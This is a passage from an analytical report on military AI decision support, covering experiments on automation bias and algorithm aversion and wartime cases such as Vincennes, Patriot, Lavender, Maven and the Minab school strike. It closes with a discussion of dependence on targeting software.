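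Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors the wrong advice caused. Cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds. If they did as well in the easier rounds, then out of 100 rounds with wrong advice they would start with 77 right answers and change about eight of them, or one in nine, to wrong ones. They would finish with about 31 wrong answers, 23 of which were already wrong before they saw the advice. The true starting accuracy was probably lower, since practice had no time limit. When the algorithm agreed with a mistake, it may also have stopped some people from reconsidering, but the experiment could not measure this because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

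The civilians were right in 52 per cent of practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to accept help, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect differences in skill at recognising aircraft. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give a rather poor measure of a person's skill.

The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying aircraft requires no technical knowledge and the average person probably still knows little about AI. They acknowledge that greater exposure since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores on knowledge and experience of AI. About 72 per cent of the cadets were men, against 43 per cent of the civilians, and fewer than half of the 529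 cadets invited completed the survey. It is reasonable to conclude that these cadets resisted wrong advice better than these civilians, but the experiment cannot isolate the reason.

### When people turn advice down

Cadets apparently rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and that the cadets were no better than the civilians at avoiding it.

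The counts make this doubtful. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the cadets failed to switch in 229 of those, or almost nine in ten. But most cadets had probably given the right answer already, so they agreed with the algorithm and had no reason to switch. The paper's figure for aversion appears to include these cases, judging by the number of rounds it reports. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Measuring aversion would require counting only the rounds in which the person's first answer was wrong and the algorithm was right.

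Stronger evidence of reluctance comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a decision support system that armed forces use for targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high.

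In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers than if it came from a decision support system, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars and ethicists for often assuming that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

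Officers can trust software less than human analysts and still scrutinise its proposals too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful review would approve 40 per cent of a set of proposed strikes. If officers approve 70 per cent when an analyst proposes them and 60 per cent when software does, they trust the software less but still approve far too many of its proposals.

A preference for human analysts isn't necessarily a mistake either. It counts as algorithm aversion only if the software is at least as reliable as the analysts, and an officer may reasonably doubt that a program understands a crowded street as well as an experienced analyst does. It is also reasonable to ask for more evidence when many civilians could die. To show that the officers were too cautious, researchers would need cases with known answers in which the software did at least as well as the analysts.

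Unlike the Israelis, the American cadets changed their answers almost equally often after advice from an AI and from a human analyst. One likely reason is that the cadets were sorting aircraft into two categories, while the Israelis were deciding whether to approve attacks that could kill bystanders. People may accept a machine's help in identifying aircraft but still want a human source before they approve an attack. Nationality, military experience and screen design also differed, so this explanation is only plausible.

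### Advice about something people can see

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an Australian experiment in which advice appeared on top of the video evidence. They asked 81 trainee officers to imagine operating a remote gun to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking a mouse. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

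In some clips a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, wearing military or civilian clothes. In others a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers gave some clips correct labels, some incorrect labels and some no labels. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a program that draws boxes around objects and names them. They made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

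Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The researchers had also told them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. This was sensible, since half the labels were incorrect. The experiment does not show that the trainees would ignore a system that was right 95 per cent of the time.

In the cabin scene, the trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the person had a camera than when the person had a rifle. Read as an ordinary logistic model, the published estimates for the clearer video imply correct decisions about 93 per cent of the time with the rifle and only 29 per cent with the camera, so most decisions in the camera clips would have been to shoot. A reliable label might have prevented many of those shots if the trainees had known it was reliable and had paid attention to it.

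The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Correct labels in the same scene had an estimated effect of zero, with a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points in either direction. A change of that size would matter to an army making thousands of such decisions.

The Australian trainees are in the same position as the reviewer in the previous section who can watch the full video and may notice that a supposed launcher is a bus. The American results on wrong advice also come from rounds in which participants could check the aircraft by sight. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds from that analysis because one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the advice that way. Neither result shows how often an officer would accept a mistake from a screen that displays only a marker and a score.

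Some experiments measure what people gain from machine advice rather than how they handle its errors. The Royal Australian Air Force describes a US Air Force experiment called DASH, in which AI doubled the number of operational problems people could address and produced three times as many solutions, with no loss of quality. This suggests that people will use advice when it helps them. But average quality does not show how people respond when a particular plan contains a serious fault.

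### Stated trust and actual use

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers about how much they would trust AI. The officers were at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future US generals and admirals study. Each officer rated imaginary systems that varied at random in nine features, including precision, degree of autonomy, civilian deaths and regulation. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the rating.

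Officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. High civilian casualties reduced trust the most, to an average of 0.47. Officers also trusted AI more if it was subject to international regulation. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

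These results show that senior officers distinguish between systems, and they suggest what would make officers more willing to adopt one. Lushenko also treats the results as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines, but no officer in the survey had to decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation.

The West Point study suggests that people's attitudes to AI may not be a good guide to how they use its advice. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. Among civilians, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Yet in the statistical model, people's attitudes to AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong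 advice, so an officer who distrusts AI in general may still accept its recommendations.

### Explanations

Shereshevsky reports that giving participants more detailed information removed the difference between their responses to human and machine sources. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, features meant to explain the system's recommendations similarly reduced algorithm aversion, and also led to more thoughtful evaluation.

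This is encouraging for designers whose systems people ignore without good reason. But greater trust in the machine does not by itself show that an explanation helps. Suppose officers accept 60 per cent of a system's correct recommendations and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. An explanation that raises these figures to 80 and 40 per cent makes the officers more trusting but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the first figure rose to 80 per cent while the second stayed at 20 per cent or fell, the explanation would have improved their judgement.

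A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs prompt users to think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who know little about AI. In the case of the bus on a dirt lot, telling the officer that the vehicle "matches the launcher profile" would probably make the flag more convincing. Showing the original video beside buses that the model had previously mistaken for launchers would give the officer something to check.

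Information about testing can also affect whether people accept advice. Kahn and colleagues described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. The cadets switched nearly twice as often after advice from the extensively tested advisers, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two kinds. The researchers see the cadets' behavior as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system normally deserves more confidence than an untested one.

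In this experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong answers at random in both conditions. Cadets who gave more weight to the tested systems were following a sensible rule, but it didn't work here. The same rule could also mislead them if a supplier exaggerated its testing, or if the army used a system in a desert after engineers had tested it in forests.

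### Training

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports the cadets' results as evidence that training works. The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and its theme for the 2024-25 academic year was humans and machines on the battlefield.

But Kahn and colleagues did not test a training course. They compared people admitted to a military academy with people who mostly had not been, and studied the two groups three years apart. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference. The cadets may have been better at such tasks before they arrived, or more motivated because they expect to use these systems in combat. Knowledge and experience of AI also did not significantly predict automation bias in the model. Both did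 matter in the nine-country study, but Kahn and colleagues had a smaller and more uniform sample, which makes such effects harder to detect.

Horowitz told Defense One that the findings suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military. An academy could test the effect of training directly and fairly easily. It could divide a class at random, teach half the students about the system's typical errors in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and test everyone in between. The test should include both correct and wrong advice, because a course that teaches students to refuse all advice would also produce a low rate of automation bias.

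### Judging before or after the advice

Everyone in the West Point study identified the aircraft before seeing the recommendation. This lets researchers see when advice changes someone's mind, but it may make people harder to influence. They have already studied the image and committed to an answer, and the screen reminds them of it.

Targeting software usually works in the opposite order. An officer first sees a marked vehicle and then decides whether the mark is correct. Nathan Wood objects to decision support systems because an analyst who receives a recommendation first may simply defer to it. The rate of 8.3 per cent may therefore be too low for officers who see the machine's answer first, but the experiment cannot show whether it is, because no participant saw the machine's answer first.

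To test whether judging before seeing the advice reduces mistakes, researchers could show the same images to two randomly chosen groups, giving one the advice at the start and the other only after an initial answer. They would compare how many final answers were wrong in each group, since people who see the advice first have no earlier answer to switch from. If judging first did reduce mistakes, an army would still have to decide where it had time to require it. An analyst with 20 seconds for each flagged vehicle can hardly form an independent view of every one, but could do so for a random sample, or for every target near a school or clinic.

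### What a short task leaves out

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. A target reviewer might get through more than a thousand cases in a shift, and work such shifts for months. Ten rounds cannot show how fatigue affects the reviewer's attention by the thousandth case, or how habits change after weeks in which the system has nearly always been right.

Reliable systems may make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This effect is hard to reproduce in short experiments. If a system makes one mistake in 100 recommendations, a participant who sees ten recommendations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a mistake. Researchers therefore tend to include many more errors than a usable system would make,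 and participants who notice may become unusually suspicious.

People can show more automation bias and still make fewer bad decisions if the system they use is wrong less often. Suppose people follow 8 per cent of the wrong advice from a system that is wrong half the time. In 1,000 recommendations, they make 40 mistakes. If another system is wrong only 1 per cent of the time and people follow 60 per cent of its wrong advice, they make six. An army would probably prefer the second system, but its reviewers would catch only four of every ten errors, so it could not count on them if the system suddenly got worse.

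Survey participants also face none of the consequences of a real attack. The cadets received a small amount of course credit for finishing, whatever answers they gave, and no one was harmed if they mistook a friendly aircraft for a hostile one or the reverse. An officer in combat could be more cautious than the cadets for fear of killing civilians, or less cautious for fear of letting an attacker escape.

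Superiors can also push people to rely on the machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation and not from an individual's bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Some teams could have a commander who demands a reason for every rejected recommendation, and others a commander who demands a reason for every approval. The same people might look biased towards algorithms under the first commander and averse to them under the second.

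The West Point study could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the researchers never saw what people did when a system failed to flag something it should have. Researchers could test for these errors by having software mark only some of the launchers in drone video and giving other analysts the same video without marks. If the analysts with marks found fewer of the launchers the software had left unmarked, the marks would have drawn their attention away from launchers they could otherwise have seen.

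## What has happened in wars where these systems were used?

Soldiers have used machine recommendations to decide when to fire for decades, but armed forces hardly ever publish which recommendations their reviewers accepted or rejected. Outsiders depend on accident inquiries, leaks, official statements and reporters with anonymous sources. Most of this material concerns attacks that killed the wrong people, so it cannot show how often people and machines were right.

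### Two air defence failures in opposite directions

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracks and guides missiles, had followed the airliner since shortly after take-off. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. By their account, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

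The US Navy's inquiry suggests that the crew misread correct data more than they considered and rejected an assessment by the Aegis system. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew had to work out from this that it was an airliner. Its altitude appeared as a number on a small screen, and they had to compare successive readings themselves to tell whether it was climbing. Several crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. One operator also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport, and reported an F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had only minutes to decide. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

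Patriot batteries, the US Army's main missile defence system, killed three allied airmen by mistake in the Iraq war of 2003. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no identification signal from the jet and had no link to the wider air picture. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. On 2 April, another Patriot battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers ready while the battery was in automatic mode, and the battery fired at once.

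The Vincennes and the first Patriot crew were in the integration stage, because people decided on each shot with a machine's help. The second Patriot battery was in the oversight stage, although the officer who ordered the launchers ready may not have realised what that order would do.

The Defense Science Board, which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. It also noted that 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units gave Patriots millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. With a million such opportunities, an error rate of one in 500,000 is enough to produce two shootdowns, and few test programmes run long enough to reveal a fault that rare.

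Both crews needed a second source of information and time to use it. Teaching crews to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but not the Tornado. Investigators could establish what the machines had displayed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace afterwards why an input produced an output. Tracing this is much harder with the learned models in newer targeting software.

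### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least two systems that propose targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a newer system produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. Forces attacked half of these. It is unclear from his figure whether reviewers rejected the other half or the air force never got to them.

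Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from a report by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks in, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had marked about 90 per cent of them correctly. Commanders then allowed officers to act on the list without reviewing the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male, because the armed groups have few women. The sources also said that superiors pressed them for more targets and accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter.

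If the 90 per cent accuracy figure held for all 37,000 names on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking each target's sex would catch only the women among them. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, the work would take about 6,200 hours, or a month of eight-hour days for 26 people. Israel had called up some 300,000 reservists, so it could probably have found 26 qualified reviewers. If the reviews really took 20 seconds, a shortage of staff is unlikely to explain why they were so short.

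The Israeli military rejected Abraham's account. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the definitions in international law and in Israel's additional rules.

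Part of this disagreement is about words. The people who maintain a program that combines phone records and contacts into a rating may see it as a database, while the officers who receive the ratings may see it as a target list. But the two accounts of the review directly contradict each other. The military has not published the records that could settle the matter, and six officers cannot know what happened in every unit.

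Kahn and colleagues partly side with the military. In a footnote citing later *Washington Post* reporting, they say the initial reports that reviews lasted only seconds were likely incorrect. They also argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

If commanders knew that one name in ten was wrong and told officers to go ahead, an officer who approved nearly every name was applying the commanders' standard rather than showing automation bias. Training that officer to be more sceptical would achieve little, and the commanders should be the ones to explain themselves. This argument fits much of Abraham's account, in which the sample check came first and the looser procedure followed, but it does not establish how long the reviews took. A lax policy can also create a bias that outlasts it, if officers who have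 approved names quickly for months keep doing so after the rules tighten.

Lavender formally belongs to the integration stage because a person approved each target. If Abraham's sources are right, the arrangement was closer to management, because commanders set the category of target, the acceptable error rate and the permitted number of civilian deaths, and software and hurried officers then applied these rules.

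### Maven before the war against Iran

American officials have been more open about the Maven Smart System, though mostly about its speed. The best-known claim is that 20 people using it matched a 2003 targeting cell of about 2,000. It comes from Emelia Probasco's 2024 study of how the XVIII Airborne Corps adopted the software, largely through exercises. Kahn and colleagues describe the gain as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting, but that figure seems to reflect the smaller staff, 20 people instead of 2,000, rather than time saved. The comparison does not include how many wrong targets each group approved, and exercises involve no real civilians who could be harmed.

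According to Air Force Times, data published in 2024 showed that Maven was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. A less accurate program can still be useful if it searches far more video and an analyst checks what it finds, but a staff of 20 has fewer people to do the checking.

An early case from Syria shows how a correct detection can contribute to a bad decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes the case, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and reporting by NPR. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The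 survivor, a man named Barakat, said the passengers were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish whether its passengers were hostile, and the commander had little time to determine this during the raid. The case belongs to the integration stage because the commander chose to attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

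Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017, and found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced civilian harm. The article's headline links the introduction of AI to an increase in harm. Maven's effect is hard to isolate, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017 and then attacked more often. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified, so nobody outside the government can compare strikes with and without it.

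### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a *Washington Post* report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, adds that Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates, ranked the targets by importance and helped evaluate strikes afterwards. The American version of Maven used Claude, a language model from Anthropic.

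It is less clear which part of the software did what. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Claude does not directly create targets. A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed the target, or only that an officer used its map to plan a strike on a target people had chosen years before. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the extent of Maven's use as unclear, and the later Reuters figure does not really settle the question.

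The pace is better documented. By 11 March, the twelfth day, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day, which is roughly one every three minutes. Reviewers had more than three minutes for many of them, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades and the two allies prepared large target lists beforehand. But circumstances can change between the day an analyst lists a building and the day a missile hits it.

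### The school in Minab

At least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war, as parents were arriving to take their children home. Iranian state media have reported between 168 and 182 deaths. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that over 100 children were killed.

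The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2015 or 2016 and that it had its own entrances. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Reuters reporting cited by Air Force Times. Yet the building was on an American target list, and one person familiar with the strike told the *Washington Post* that it was listed as a factory.

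American staff had several chances to correct the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of possible targets and assigns an agency to update each one. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer imagery, but Oman Observer reports that Iran's navy had not been a priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note. According to The Decoder, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* report, the note went unseen because the systems did not communicate with one another.

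Three sources told CNN that staff had repeatedly received alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three people familiar with the vetting process also told the *Washington Post* that older targets may not have been reviewed again, given the speed and scale of the campaign.

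One possible safeguard was mostly gone before the war began. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which ran the war, shrank from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year, though some of them may have been defending their own work. Nobody can say whether a larger team would have looked at this building, but mapping nearby civilians is the sort of check that could have found a school.

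A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault for the deadly school strike in Iran and pointed to outdated targeting data. Investigators also examined whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who attribute the mistake to people working from old information. Reviewers who did not compare new satellite images with older ones had little reason to doubt that they were looking at a military site, according to Semafor.

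The available accounts support the view that no image classifier mistook a school for a factory. But people and AI worked together, so blaming only one of them leaves out part of the explanation. Software that turns a database into a ranked list with coordinates passes on the database's mistakes faster than a staff can recheck them. If only one in 500 of those 5,500 targets had an equally outdated entry, American forces would have attacked 11 wrong places. Several officers may have reviewed the school's entry, but if they all saw the same old label, their reviews were not independent checks.

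In September, experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This fits the explanation of old data, because a missile can hit its intended point even when the planners are wrong about what is there. The experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

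Pentagon investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the report was then delayed because the military had to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to Egypt Independent. In October, Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections (*Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

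### Drones and automatic guns in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use AI to process data and select targets, according to Chatham House. Kahn and colleagues list Delta, GisArta and Kropyva among the Ukrainian systems that combine battlefield reports and make recommendations. People still decide whether to attack, so these systems belong to the integration stage. The war in Ukraine also provides more evidence than those in Gaza or Iran of what happens when software takes over part of the attack itself.

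Jamming is the main reason for adding terminal guidance to small attack drones. A pilot who steers a drone by video often loses the picture in the last few hundred metres, because the enemy jams the signal or hills and buildings block it as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such technology raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

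A person has chosen the target, so this is also integration, much like the AMRAAM missile described earlier. But after the link fails, nobody can call the drone off. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, long enough for a soldier to raise a white flag or for a civilian to run up to a wounded man. The tracker could also switch to the wrong vehicle when the right one passes behind a tree. Bondar's figures measure how often drones hit what the pilot marked, but not how often the pilot marked the right thing or how often conditions changed.

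Some drones may also choose their targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone called the V2U that could search for and select targets by itself. If Russian units use it that way, a person sets the mission and the weapon picks the target, which is management. Wreckage can show that a drone carries a camera and a powerful processor, but much less about what the operators allow the software to do.

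Automatic guns are in the oversight stage. In 2025 Ukrainian developers presented Sky Sentinel, a turret that finds, tracks and fires at incoming drones with almost no human involvement. Nobody approves each shot, as with a warship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode. The task is easier to limit than a search for soldiers, because large attack drones fly along fairly predictable paths and have nobody on board. The turret could still hit friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries have, and bullets that miss can cause harm where they land.

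Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. A pilot who marks the wrong van and a planner who approves an old database entry have both given a reliable machine the wrong target, but the planner had days or years to notice the mistake.

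### How much the evidence can support

| Case | Stage of control | Main evidence | What outsiders cannot check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vincennes | Integration | Navy inquiry with recorded system data | Why crew members misread the data |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Integration | British and American inquiries | The full American review, beyond its public summary |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Oversight | American inquiries and Scharre's account | The same |
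| Lavender | Integration on paper, perhaps management in practice | Six anonymous officers and an official denial | Length of reviews, rejected names, later error rates |
| Baghdadi raid | Integration | Manson's book and a survivor | The second Pentagon review |
| Minab | Integration | Satellite images, video, anonymous officials, UN experts | The Pentagon's findings and Maven's exact part |
| Guided drones in Ukraine | Integration, but out of the loop after the link fails | Developers, officials and analysts | How often the tracker or the pilot picked wrongly |
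| Automatic turrets in Ukraine | Oversight | Developers | False alarms and near misses |

The older cases have the best evidence, because recorded data allowed investigators to compare what the machine displayed with what people reported. For Lavender, outsiders have to weigh the accounts of officers who spoke out against that of the military, which has a reputation to protect. The officers gave specific details against their own interest, which makes their accounts more credible, but they may have served in unusual units or remembered the worst days most clearly.

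Several news organisations reported outdated data in the Minab case, and satellite images independently confirm that the site had changed. The claim about ignored alerts is weaker because it rests on three anonymous sources. Officials who want to protect a software programme have a reason to blame hurried colleagues, who in turn have a reason to blame the software. Different newspapers that quote anonymous officials may also have spoken to the same person.

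### Why experiments and field reports seem to disagree

In the experiments described in the previous section, Israeli military personnel trusted a decision support system less than they trusted human intelligence officers. Abraham's sources, from the same armed forces, described colleagues who approved almost everything a machine produced. Both accounts can be accurate, because participants in the experiments said what they would choose, while Abraham's sources described what their superiors expected.

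Orders can make a reviewer's opinion of the software almost irrelevant. An officer who doubts Lavender's ratings may still approve a name if commanders have decided that a rating and a quick check are enough. An experiment that gives participants a free choice will reveal doubts that a record of real approvals would not show.

Quotas also limit how many proposals people can reject. If superiors expect 50 targets by the evening and the software proposes 60, reviewers can reject at most ten, or 17 per cent, even if a careful review would reject 24. Sceptical reviewers can influence which proposals they reject, but not how many strikes go ahead.

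Time pressure has a similar effect, because people with no time to look for a reason to refuse will seldom find one. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds is better than none, but Lavender's reviewers reportedly had 20.

Reviewers who are reluctant to trust a system in a short experiment may become less so after long use. They seldom hear about their own mistakes, because a man killed after a wrong approval may stay on the list as a militant. Even a sceptic who never hears a complaint could reasonably begin to think the system was reliable. This explanation is plausible, but no one has followed the same officers from their first week with such software to their sixth month.

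If CNN's sources are right, the staff behind the Minab strike relied too much on a machine when they accepted an old target entry, and too little when they ignored alerts that a new check was needed. A better explanation for both errors than general trust or distrust of software, which cannot explain both, is that people under pressure accept output that lets the work go ahead and discount output that would delay it. The Vincennes crew likewise overlooked data that should have stopped them from firing, and the first Patriot crew accepted a label that indicated they should fire.

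This pattern could partly result from which cases get investigated. Investigators study attacks that killed the wrong people, and in all such cases somebody decided to go ahead or let a machine do so. When an officer wrongly rejects a correct recommendation, there is no attack to investigate, and the target may never come up again. The Israeli experiments suggest that such refusals could be common. To find out, an army would have to keep every rejected proposal and check a sample later. For Minab, the Pentagon could start by publishing how many alerts its platform issued before 28 February, how many led to a new check, and who had the authority to dismiss the rest.

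## Do people become dependent on machine-shaped judgements?

An officer who depends on a system's recommendations can have full authority to refuse a target but no way of finding a better one. This dependence can build up over years in which most of the recommendations are good. Experiments and wartime reports mostly cover how people treat a recommendation once they have it, rather than what they could do without it.

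### Use, reliance, dependence and domination

"Dependence" could mean anything from consulting a machine to obeying one, so the table separates four conditions, using the search for missile launchers in drone video as an example.

| Condition | In the launcher search | What people can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Analysts watch the video themselves and treat the software's marks as a second opinion | Reach the same judgement unaided, a little more slowly |
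| Reliance | Analysts look only at marked vehicles, but the army has kept the people and skills for a full search | Go back to searching by eye, at some cost |
| Dependence | The army has moved the analysts to other work, and nobody else can search the video or test the marks | Accept or refuse the marks, but not check or replace them |
| Machine domination | The software sends a drone after the commander has refused the strike, or without anyone's authority | Try to stop the drone |

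Relying on software is often sensible, since few people would inspect 10,000 vehicles by eye if software could do most of the work well. Reliance gradually becomes dependence as returning to unaided work gets slower and more expensive. An army that would need three years to restore unaided searching is far more dependent on the software than one that could do it in a day.

Machine domination is a different problem from dependence. A drone that ignores an order to return is an example of domination, even if the army could easily fight without it. A Harpy that attacks a radar matching the profile its operators loaded is not an example, because it is acting on their authority, even though nobody approves the individual attack. Dependence can also occur without domination, as when a headquarters relies completely on software that only proposes targets and always waits for an answer.

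### Authority without an alternative

The strongest reason to worry about dependence is that an army could lose the ability to overrule machines even if they always obey. A commander who wants to overrule a recommendation needs a reason and usually an alternative. Finding these takes information from another source, the skill to interpret it, time, and staff. An army can lose all four unintentionally, through decisions that may each be reasonable at the time. It might stop paying informants because phone data are cheaper, and young analysts might never learn to search video unaided. Headquarters might use the time saved to ask for more targets, and the finance ministry might cut posts that now look unnecessary.

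A military staff that relies on targeting software can lose the ability to select targets without it, and the loss goes unnoticed while the software works. If the commander then learns that the software mislabels buses, the commander can still refuse every target on its list, but the staff may be unable to produce another. A commander whose troops are under attack cannot refuse for long, so approving the targets becomes the only practical option, although no rule has changed. If reviewers see only the data the software used, they may never learn that any target should have been refused.

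### Practice and moral skill

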